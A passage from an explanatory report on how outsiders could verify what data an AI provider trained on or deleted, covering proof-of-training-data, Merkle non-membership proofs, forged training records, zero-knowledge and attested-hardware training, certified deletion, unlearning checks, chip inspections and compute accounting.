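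Jia and colleagues designed their scheme only to stop cheats who use less computing power than honest training would take. Other researchers soon found ways around it, and one follow-up is titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A provider hiding its use of customer data also differs from the cheats Jia and colleagues had in mind, because it has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more for a false record.

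### Fixing the data before training starts

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to resist cheats with far more computing power. In their scheme, proof-of-training-data, the provider gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, the settings and the checkpoints. Before training, the provider also has to hash every data item and compute a random seed from the hashes:

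s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the data items and r is a short random number that the provider picks. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order of the data in training. If the provider trains on the firm's agreement and later deletes it from the list, the shorter list gives a different seed and a completely different order, which won't match the saved checkpoints.

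The verifier can check the order of the training data because a model's loss on a text is unusually low just after it trains on that text. Choi and colleagues sample 1% of the data in each segment and measure how much the model's loss on that sample fell between the checkpoints before and after the segment. These checks use about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. They expose invented checkpoints, data that the provider listed but skipped, and records that join two runs.

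A verifier can't find extra data by measuring loss, because it can't measure the loss on a text it doesn't know about. It has to re-run segments of the training run instead. In tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% more from a different source. Re-running the segment revealed both additions. But each segment covered about 490 million tokens, so a merger agreement of 50,000 tokens would add only 0.01%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations. A few customer prompts would be just as hard to find.

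A verifier who has a copy of the firm's agreement could also measure the model's loss on it at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop. This comparison would be better than any the firm can make from outside. The drop would still be small, since a single exposure left only a faint trace in the OLMo experiment, and part of the drop could fade before the next checkpoint.

The law firm can't be the verifier, because the job requires access to the provider's weights and everyone else's data, as well as hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the provider can't hash those attempts before the model makes them.

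### How many segments to check

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and in one of them the provider trained on customer prompts that it left out of the record. A verifier who re-runs 50 segments at random has a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of picking that one. If the provider altered b segments, the chance of picking at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − b/1,000)^50

which is about 40% for 10 altered segments and 95% for 60. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment, the verifier would have to re-run 950 of them, which costs almost as much as repeating the whole training run.

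A provider with only a little data to hide would therefore put it all in one segment. Re-running the segments with the largest weight changes doesn't help much, since a few prompts barely move the weights. The 5% chance of catching it is optimistic, because the verifier may re-run the right segment and find that the difference is within the tolerance δ. Repeated audits improve the odds. If the provider hid data this way in 20 successive models, and re-running the right segment always exposed it, the verifier would have about a 64% chance of catching it at least once.

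*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes the checks much finer by recording every training step. Its software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. A hash of that record determines whether the software replays the step, so the trainer can't tell in advance which steps the software will replay. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer with 1% of steps replayed.

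At that rate, the software has a 1% chance of catching an undeclared change to one step, 18% for 20 steps and 95% for 300. Liu and Sharma were mainly concerned with larger-scale cheating, such as adding enough harmful examples to corrupt a model. Their software detects that almost every time, but it would probably miss a handful of undeclared prompts.

Liu and Sharma's checking program runs on the trainer's own machine. The practical version relies on scrambled code that the trainer supposedly can't take apart or imitate. This protection is probably enough for academic leaderboards, which they built it for, but an AI company with skilled engineers and a strong motive might defeat it.

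### Proving that a document is absent

Once the provider has committed to a dataset, it can prove that a particular document isn't in it without showing the firm the other documents. The standard tool is a sorted Merkle tree. The provider hashes every document and arranges the hashes in increasing order. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together and repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains. The provider publishes the root before training.

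To prove that a hash is at a certain place in the row, the provider reveals the other hashes needed to recompute the root. For a billion documents, this takes about 30 hashes, or roughly one kilobyte.

Suppose the row begins 0a13, 2b70, 4c91, 8d05, and the hash of the firm's agreement is 3f6e. The provider proves that 2b70 is in second place and 4c91 in third. In a sorted row, 3f6e would have to be between them, but they are adjacent, so the agreement is not in the committed dataset. A dishonest provider could leave the row unsorted and put 3f6e somewhere else, so an auditor has to check the order of the whole row once.

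The proof covers only the exact file the firm hashed. If the provider removed a client's name or the page numbers, or split the agreement in two, the hashes would be different. Developers routinely clean and split text before training, so a provider could honestly prove that the file was absent even if it had trained the model on nearly every sentence of the agreement.

Hashing shorter passages makes the search less sensitive to small edits. Liu and Sharma's record includes a hash of every run of L consecutive tokens, so a verifier can search for fragments of a document. With L = 50, a 2,000-token document contains 1,951 overlapping runs, and changing one token alters at most 50 of them. But 40 evenly spaced changes, which a thorough privacy filter might make, would alter every run. Shorter runs are more likely to remain unchanged after editing, but they also match standard contract clauses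 more often. A paraphrase or translation might share no run with the original.

An auditor could search the training data for similar meaning instead of identical wording. The provider would have to give the auditor access to the data, and the two would have to agree on how similar a text must be to count as a match.

### Forged training records

More fundamentally, the same model can have more than one plausible training history. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that two datasets with no items in common can produce practically the same weights. It concludes that an auditor can't establish from the weights alone which data a model learned from, and has to examine how the training was done.

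Training records can be forged because each training step uses only the average gradient of a small batch of data. In a model with a single weight, a batch of two documents with gradients 5 and 1 has an average gradient of 3. Two other documents with gradients 4 and 2 have the same average, so they move the weight by the same amount. In a real model the gradient has one number for every weight, so a forger can normally find only a close match.

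Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri turned this into a defence for a company accused of training on someone's data in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023). For each batch containing the disputed item, they drew 200 batches without it and recorded the one whose gradient was closest to the original's. A verifier who re-ran the forged record would get nearly the same model. The method worked for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The models had between about 60,000 and 6 million weights.

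The method fails for unusual items, which have no good substitute. By analogy, a provider would probably find it easier to forge training records that leave out a standard lease than records that leave out a merger agreement with odd terms.

Two later studies give reason to doubt that forgery would work against a careful verifier. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors in forged records with the differences that honest re-runs produce. When the forger replaced whole batches, the errors were several orders of magnitude larger than the honest differences, so a verifier with a tight tolerance would detect the forgery. When the forger replaced only one item in a batch of 2,000, the results were inconsistent, and at some points in training the error was close to the honest differences. The law firm's agreement might well be one item in a large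 batch, so these results don't fully resolve the firm's concern.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and four colleagues, gives mathematical conditions that a verifier can check on a saved checkpoint. If they hold, no other set of data could have produced exactly the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Baluta presents the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data "beyond reasonable doubt".

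That guarantee covers only exact reproduction. A verifier who accepts anything within a tolerance δ could still accept a close forgery. The provider would therefore have to train in a way that others can repeat bit for bit, which most large training runs don't allow.

Fixing the data order in advance is a more practical defence. Kong and colleagues' forger looks for substitute batches after seeing the gradients. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, the list of data determines the batches, and removing one item reshuffles all of them, so the forger cannot choose them. A provider that published a hash of its dataset before training therefore has much better evidence than one that produces a log after somebody accuses it.

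### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training removes the need for sampling. The provider commits to the data and weights and writes every calculation in the run as a set of equations. It then produces a short cryptographic proof that all the equations hold, which the verifier can check without seeing the data or weights. If the provider added one undeclared document to one of the 1,000 segments, the equations for that step would fail and the provider could not produce a valid proof. This raises the chance of detection from 5% to almost 100%.

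The verifier learns the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof system effectively encodes it, and companies often treat their methods as trade secrets.

The main problem is how long the proofs take to compute. *zkDL* (2023) describes its proof as the first such proof for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma quote its speed as under a second per step for 10 million weights. Other systems are much slower. According to published figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen, a 2024 system that can combine proofs across many steps, needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about 184 days to prove, and GPT-2 has about twelve times as many weights as the classifier.

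Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it changes only a small add-on to a fixed model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this the natural starting point. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a committed dataset and a policy on which items are allowed. If the provider swaps in a forbidden item, the proof fails. A provider could adopt a policy that excludes all customer prompts, but the proof would still depend on honest labels, because a prompt mislabelled as licensed web text would pass.

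In ZKAudit, a 2024 system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the provider first proves that its committed weights came from its committed data. Auditors can then request the result of any function of the weights and data, with a proof that the result is correct. The function could in principle be a search for passages similar to the firm's agreement, which would catch near-duplicates that a Merkle tree misses. ZKAudit needs 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million weights.

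Liang and colleagues avoid most of this work by proving something about the finished model instead of its training. The provider commits to the weights, the auditor then picks a text, and the provider proves the model's loss on it. Proving the main calculations for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues timed the parts separately and added them up, so a complete proof could take longer.

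This doesn't directly show what the training data contained, but it could help with the canary test. That test works best with the model's loss, which a provider might withhold or misreport. With Liang and colleagues' method, an auditor could obtain trustworthy losses for all 1,000 of the firm's random strings without seeing the weights. At 50 seconds each, that would take about 14 hours. The provider commits to the weights first, so it couldn't retrain the model to hide the planted string after learning which strings the firm was testing.

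### Training inside attested hardware

Verifying training with attested hardware is much faster than with a cryptographic proof. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) trains models in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the training program, the dataset and the resulting weights. Common operations took less than 11% longer than they did without these measurements.

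Large datasets don't fit into protected memory, so the program in the TEE has to fetch records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the machine's owner could change a record between two reads. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that ignores order. For example, if the program simply added the hashes, records with hashes 17, 42 and 5 would give 64 in any order, and replacing the 5 with an 8 would give 67. The real method makes it practically impossible to find a different set of records that gives the same result.

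The firm can't tell from a dataset hash alone whether its agreement was included. PAL\*M can also attest to calculations on a dataset, such as statistics, and a provider could use the same mechanism for a search program. The hardware would then sign a statement that the program had searched the dataset with that hash for the firm's text, or anything close to it, and found nothing.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues) from the threats they consider. A provider that owns the server could therefore still try to forge the signed statement with the memory-bus attacks.

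| Method | Largest model measured | Cost | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training compute, plus re-run segments | Declared data and its order; misses small additions |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | Recorded data, with 1% of steps replayed |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Every step |
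| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | Every step, plus later questions about the data |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds per text, main calculations only | The finished model's loss, not its training data |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Language models on H100 hardware | Under 11% more time for common operations | Program, data and resulting weights, if the hardware is sound |

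### Auditing a custom model

Some customers want the provider to train on their data. The law firm might pay for a version of a commercial model fine-tuned on its own contracts, which it can use but not download. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents AFTune, which lets such a customer check that the provider used the agreed data and settings. AFTune is designed so that the training itself runs at nearly full speed on ordinary chips.

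AFTune divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. The provider stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and a TEE at the provider recomputes them and compares the results. The TEE needs to hold only one block at a time, and the customer never sees the weights.

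The sampling limit applies here too. Training a 32-layer model for 3,000 steps produces 8,000 blocks if each block covers 4 layers and 3 steps. If one of them is false, the customer has to check 400 for a 5% chance of finding it.

AFTune also covers the model's later answers. The provider records hashes while producing an answer, and the customer can have a TEE confirm that the answer came from the audited weights. Jin and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs for this but found them too slow, citing up to 15 minutes for one token from a 13-billion-weight model.

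An AFTune audit can show that the provider trained the firm's model on the firm's contracts. The provider could also add those contracts to another model's training set without changing the audit's result.

### Other models and other copies

All of these methods have the same gap because each one covers only a single identified model. Suppose the provider trains model A on licensed text, commits to the data in advance and passes every check. It also trains model B on the same text plus customer prompts, and serves B to the law firm under A's name. Every statement in the proof about A is true, but the proof doesn't cover the model the firm is using.

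To close this part of the gap, the provider has to show that the weights used to answer the firm's prompts have the same hash as the weights in the proof. AFTune does this for sampled answers. An attested server can do it for every answer, but only if the signed statement includes the weights, because a general-purpose loader has the same measurement whether it loads A or B.

Even if the firm can confirm that it is using A, the provider could use B internally to write training examples for A's successor. This would get around a data commitment as well as planted facts. The provider could truthfully list every example, and a search of the list might find no trace of the firm's agreement. Jia and colleagues' rule that an earlier model needs its own proof would have to extend to every model that wrote any of the training data.

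The proof also doesn't cover what the provider does later. A training record from January doesn't show whether the firm's prompts are still in a log, or whether the provider will train on them in June. To rule out another training run, someone would have to account for what all of the provider's chips were doing, and a customer can't do that from outside.

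## Can a provider prove that it has deleted your data?

The law firm ends its contract and asks the provider to delete the merger agreement from storage and from any model trained on it. A minute later, the firm receives a message that the deletion succeeded. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo) describes the usual deletion program as a black box that returns one bit, success or failure, which the user has to trust.

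### Why a message can't prove deletion

A longer message wouldn't help, because a dishonest provider can send anything an honest provider could compute from the file before deleting it, and still keep a copy. Copying leaves no trace on the original, so the firm receives the same evidence in both cases.

Encrypting the file doesn't change this. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking a document in a safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up the document, but someone who erases an encrypted file can keep a copy and decrypt it if the key ever leaks.

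Even honest providers have trouble deleting data completely. *IoT Expunge* (2020), a study of data from connected devices, divides deletion in the cloud into finding every replica, cached copy and derived record, and erasing each one so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. The study addresses how to verify the erasure. It assumes that the data sits on a single storage device and leaves the search for copies as "a significant independent problem". At a large AI service, with its logs, caches and backups, the search probably takes most of the effort.

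A proof of deletion is therefore possible only where something limits copying.

### Filling a device's memory

If a device has a known, fixed amount of memory, filling it with new data leaves no room for the old. Perito and Tsudik turned this idea into a proof of secure erasure in 2010. The verifier sends the device random data as long as its whole memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of that data, using the last bits it received as the key. The device can't start the calculation until those bits arrive, so it has to store everything that came before them. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it overwrites the old data. A device that kept 16 bytes of old data would have to guess the 128 random bits it had no room for, with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

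*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, erasing between 2 and 8 kilobytes. Runs took between 1.3 and 31 seconds with the fastest hash function for each device. The quickest run guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Most older protocols also assume that the device is isolated, since another computer could otherwise compute the answer for it. Newer ones, such as those in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), time the device's replies over many rounds, so that an answer from a distant computer would arrive too late. With 71 timed rounds, a device with 8 kilobytes of memory has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing without erasing 90% of that memory.

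None of this carries over well to an AI provider. The firm doesn't know how many disks the provider owns. Filling even one petabyte over a 10-gigabit connection would take about nine days and destroy other customers' data. Timing doesn't help much, because an accomplice in the next rack would add only a few nanoseconds of delay, and the firm would need its own clock inside the data centre to detect it.

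The protocols are also meant for removing malware. The owner of a cleaned device doesn't care whether a copy of the malware exists elsewhere, whereas the law firm's concern is that the provider may have a copy of the firm's data elsewhere.

### Destroying the only key

If every copy of a file is encrypted, a provider can make them all unreadable, including backups, by destroying the only key, without having to find each copy. The American standards institute NIST (2025) calls this cryptographic erase, and its guidance covers how to destroy keys and when it may be acceptable to manage them outside the storage device. But proving deletion then requires showing that nobody copied the key, which is typically 32 bytes long and much easier to hide than a file.

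Trusted hardware can help a provider prove deletion. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023) proposes a separate enclave, a protected area on an Intel SGX chip, for each file. The enclave encrypts the file and manages its key, so destroying the enclave deletes the file. The owner can also check random samples with zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that the server encrypted the data.

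As with attested inference, before uploading anything, the firm would have to check that the program in the enclave never exports the key or saves it to disk. Before shutting down, the program could sign a statement that it had overwritten the key.

That statement is only as reliable as the hardware, and several of the memory-bus attacks worked on SGX. Like attestation, it doesn't cover readable copies made outside the enclave. The firm could hold and destroy the key itself, but an ordinary AI model needs readable text to answer, so the provider will have had a readable copy at some point.

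### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum states can't in general be copied, which makes a real certificate of deletion possible. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the sender stores random bits in quantum particles, called qubits, choosing one of two encodings, A or B, for each. Measuring a qubit in the encoding the sender used reveals its bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender masks the message with a hash of the bits in encoding A and records the bits in encoding B to check for deletion later.

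To delete the message, the server measures every qubit in encoding B and returns the results, which are ordinary bits. The sender compares them with the check bits. The server doesn't know which qubits use which encoding, so if it tries to save the message by measuring everything in encoding A, it gets each check bit right only half the time. With 100 check bits, it would pass about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Broadbent and Islam prove that no other strategy gives the server a much better chance of both producing a valid certificate and recovering the message when it later receives the key.

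The server must not get the key before it produces the certificate. If it has both the key and the qubits, it can read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a valid certificate. This rules out the scheme for an ordinary AI service, which has to read the prompt.

*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) makes the idea more practical for customers, who need only an ordinary computer and connection. The server prepares the quantum state by following the customer's instructions, and anyone can check the deletion certificate. The customer can also retrieve the data and delete it from the server in a single procedure. The security of the method assumes that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is too hard for quantum computers to solve.

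Their method also works with fully homomorphic encryption, so a provider could in principle compute on a prompt it can't read and later prove that it had deleted the prompt. But the provider would need a quantum computer to store the prompt, and running a large model on encrypted data takes an enormous amount of computation.

### Removing a document from a model

Even if the provider erased every copy of the agreement, a model trained on it would keep the same weights. Machine unlearning is meant to deal with this, and researchers distinguish between exact and approximate methods.

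In exact unlearning, the provider trains the model again from the start without the document. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) reduces the computation this takes with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training. The provider splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their answers. It trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each slice. To remove a document, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the checkpoint before the slice that contained it.

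With 20 shards, one request affects about 5% of the data. The saving disappears if many people ask at once, because 100 requests spread at random would have a 99.4% chance of reaching any given shard. Developers of large language models also generally train one network on all their data, so using SISA would require them to change how they build models.

In approximate unlearning, the provider adjusts the existing weights to get close to what retraining would have produced. One method that Thudi and colleagues describe, amnesiac machine learning, records how far each item moved the weights and later subtracts those movements:

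new weights = old weights − the sum of the updates computed on the deleted item

A model with a single weight shows why subtracting a document's update removes its influence only approximately. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the value of a document. A document with value 4 moves it to 2, and a second document with value 2 leaves it there. Subtracting the first document's update gives 0, but training on the second document alone would have given 1. The second document had no effect only because the first had already moved the weight. Other approximate methods run training in reverse, raising the model's loss on the deleted item.

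### Testing for a planted pattern

A customer who expects to request deletion can prepare a way to check it. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which some users secretly mark part of their data before handing it over for training. With images, a user picks four pixels, sets them to a fixed value and relabels the marked images with a wrong answer chosen at random. A model trained on them learns to give that answer for images with the pattern. After the deletion request, the user sends new marked images and counts how often the model gives the wrong answer they planted.

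The null hypothesis is that the provider deleted the data. Let q be the probability of the planted answer in that case, and p the probability if the provider kept using the data. The user accuses the provider if the share r of planted answers exceeds a threshold t, so there are two ways to be wrong:

α = probability that r > t, if the provider deleted the data

β = probability that r ≤ t, if the provider kept it

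For handwritten digits, p was 95.6% and q was 11%. With 30 test images and α limited to 0.1%, the user accuses the provider after ten or more planted answers. The table gives β for this and other cases when 5% of users mark half of their data.

| Data | p, data kept | q, data deleted | β with 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.6% | 11.0% | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| Handwritten digits, provider tries to remove patterns | 66.6% | 10.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
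| Photographs (ImageNet) | 93.9% | 0.08% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| News articles, four words replaced | 95.6% | 26.5% | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

A clean result is stronger evidence here than it is for an ordinary training canary, because the user can measure p just before asking for deletion. If the pattern worked before the request and fails afterward, the model has changed. Deletion may not be the cause, since further training can also overwrite a pattern. Sommer and colleagues advise measuring p close to the request.

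The method also works only if the provider doesn't know who is asking. Otherwise, it could answer each user with a model that left out only that user's data. The result also covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether the data remains in stored files or other models.

The law firm is in a weaker position than these users, who supplied labelled examples to a service that openly trained on them. The firm could use its invented property projects in the same way, but only if the model had learned them before the request.

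Researchers also check unlearning with membership inference, testing whether a deleted item still scores like training data. Sommer and colleagues rejected this method as too inaccurate and too dependent on knowledge of the provider's model.

### Passing the test without forgetting

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, separates behavioural checks like these from parametric ones, which examine the model's parameters. A weakness of behavioural checks is that the provider controls the answers. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) found that a dishonest provider can pass verification while keeping what the model learned from the data.

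Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested this on image classifiers by changing the models' answers but not how they processed the images internally. On average, the deceptions succeeded about 97% of the time. They propose comparing the model's internal activity before and after the claimed unlearning, both on the deleted items and on similar items the provider was allowed to keep. If the activity changes much more for the deleted items, that is evidence of unlearning. This check rejected over 99% of the deceptive models.

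To use it, a verifier has to run both the old and the new model with special software and trust that the software reports their activity correctly. A regulator might get the access needed to do this, but an ordinary customer won't. The check also works only if the provider serves customers the same model it submitted.

### Why the weights can't settle it

Even an auditor with the complete weights can't tell whether the provider unlearned a document, because different data can produce practically the same weights, as the work on forged training records showed. Thudi and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual definition of approximate unlearning, which requires only that the weights be close to weights that training without the document could have produced. Where a forgery is possible, the original model already meets this definition, so the provider can claim to have unlearned the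 document without changing anything.

They compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder hands over an identical one borrowed from somebody else, and the castle stays as it was.

A record of retraining doesn't necessarily prove deletion, because the provider could forge it. The provider has the real training history and needs to replace only the batches that contained the document, whereas a thief who stole the finished model would have to invent the whole history. In Thudi and colleagues' tests on a small digit-recognition network, substitute batches of 1,000 images reproduced a training step with an error of about 10⁻⁶. Larger batches made forgery easier, because averages over many images differ less from one another.

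Other researchers doubt that forging often works in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* finds that forged batches usually leave detectable errors, and *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that a randomly drawn data point will almost never be a good substitute unless someone has engineered the data. An auditor can use these results only with the training record, not with the weights alone.

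If the weights could have arisen without the agreement, the firm arguably has little to fear from them. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of deniability resembles a privacy guarantee, but it is less reassuring when the provider picked the substitutes because they have the same effect as the agreement. They conclude, it seems correctly, that the only claim about unlearning an auditor can check is that the provider ran a particular procedure on particular data.

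### Proving the procedure

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) bases a cryptographic protocol on that conclusion. Each time the provider adds data, it publishes hashes of the model and the dataset, with a proof of training. When a customer asks for deletion, the provider proves that it ran the agreed unlearning algorithm and moved the customer's record to a list of deleted records. Every later training proof must also show that none of the new records is on that list, so the provider can't secretly put the record back.

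The proofs take a long time even for tiny models. Proving the training of a linear regression on 100 data points took about four and a half minutes, and proving that retraining had removed ten of them took about five. When the algorithm removed the points by running training in reverse instead of retraining, the proof took 53 seconds. For a neural network with four hidden neurons and roughly 50 weights, the training proof took 24 minutes.

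Even with faster proofs, a provider could add the same agreement again under another customer's name, because the protocol identifies each record by its content and a unique number. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this out of scope because an honest customer might really have the same document. The proof also shows only that the agreed algorithm ran, so if that algorithm is approximate, some of the document's influence may remain.

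A later design, *zkUnlearner* (2025), adds defences against two published ways of forging batches. Like the proofs of training, it can't rule out a second model that the provider never declared.

### Forgotten text that comes back

Researchers mostly use approximate methods to remove content from large language models, and the removed content can return. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, compressed unlearned models by storing each weight in 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general abilities retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% afterwards.

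This is probably because these methods barely change the weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, compression that rounds both values to 0.5 erases the change.

Further training can have a similar effect. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related text. General information about the Harry Potter series was enough to make a model recite passages from the books that it had supposedly forgotten. Even if a test finds no trace of the data on the day of deletion, the data may therefore resurface in the compressed version that the provider serves, or after the model's next update.

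### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators have sometimes avoided these difficulties by making a company delete the entire model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete both the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

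Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The risk of prison gives an executive a strong reason not to lie, so a sworn statement offers a customer more assurance than an ordinary deletion message. But model weights can be copied like any other file, and the statement couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy.

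## Which of these tools would help an outside auditor check how a model was trained?

When the FTC made Everalbum delete its face-recognition models, it relied on a sworn statement that the company had done so. With technical means of checking, a regulator could ask for more than a statement, as could a safety auditor or a government that has agreed with a rival to limit how each trains AI. They would want to know whether a declared training run followed declared rules, and some tools that are inadequate for customers work much better for this purpose.

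### What an auditor has that a customer lacks

The law firm sees only the model's answers. An auditor may be able to examine the weights and training data, repeat parts of the run, interview employees and visit the data centre. It may also have legal authority. A company that refuses to cooperate with a financial audit looks guilty. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes treating AI developers the same way.

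This access makes several methods more useful. Planted strings and membership inference work best with the model's loss, which an auditor with the weights can calculate without the provider's help. An auditor can also check the order of a Merkle tree and act as the verifier for proof-of-training-data. The access doesn't make traceable secrets more useful, since they don't detect training.

An auditor may also ask broader questions, such as how much computation a training run used, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, and how the model did on safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an auditor has to check both that declared uses of AI chips are accurately reported and within the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Training records help only with checking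 the declared uses.

The opponent may also be stronger, since a state that wanted to cheat might control the data centre, its staff and even the chipmaker. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", one that will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply.

### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit's 2023 proposal combines records on the chips, records at the data centre and a register of who owns the chips.

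A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights across many chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip's work at random moments, copies the weights in that chip's memory to storage and computes a hash of them. It then saves the hash where the owner can't change it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The pauses have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

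The developer keeps a training transcript for each run and gives the inspectors hashes of it. For every snapshot of model weights the inspectors find, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors re-run parts of the transcript to see whether it could have produced the snapshot, then check the data and settings against the rules. They run these checks on a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors learn whether the run passed but don't see the raw data or weights.

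The inspectors also need to know that the developer has no secret chips. An international directory would record each AI chip's owner from the factory onwards. Shavit considered this feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the directory, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site.

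The transcript check is the least developed part because Shavit does not solve the problem of reliably rejecting forged transcripts. Committing to the data in advance would help, except with reinforcement learning. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it looks for undeclared nuclear work.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a 30-day run. That is about what it would take to train PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, on NVIDIA H100 chips at full speed. If u is the share of chips used, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, T the length of the run in days and s the number of chips inspected, then

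probability of finding a snapshot from the run = 1 − (1 − u(1 − e^(−fT)))^s

If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1), about 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one. Each inspection therefore has a 0.95% chance of finding evidence, and inspectors need to check about 240 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit gives a figure of just under 3,000 inspections a year for a run of this size.

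Larger runs are easier to catch. Sixty inspections a year would be enough to catch the same developer training a hypothetical model with a trillion weights. Shavit also estimated that watching ten million chips worldwide for any run of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

If the developer fine-tunes a model on the law firm's prompts using eight chips for one day, each chip has only a 9.5% chance of saving a snapshot that day, so 240 inspections would have about a 0.2% chance of finding one.

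### Accounting for GPU-hours

An auditor can compare the total computation the chips performed with the amount the declared runs required, instead of sampling chips. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs running for 30 days provides

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

If the declared runs explain 95% of these GPU-hours, 360,000 remain unexplained. The auditor can then rule out a hidden run that would have needed a million GPU-hours on this cluster. But if the GPUs are H100s working at 40% of their top speed, the unexplained hours are more than enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020.

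The same gap leaves room for 1,875 small fine-tunes, each using eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. If better measurement cut the unexplained share from 5% to 0.01%, three would still fit.

The provider could train on the firm's agreement without a separate run by adding it to the declared one. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 100 billion weights and an agreement of 50,000 tokens, that is 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 75 seconds on one of the 10,000 GPUs.

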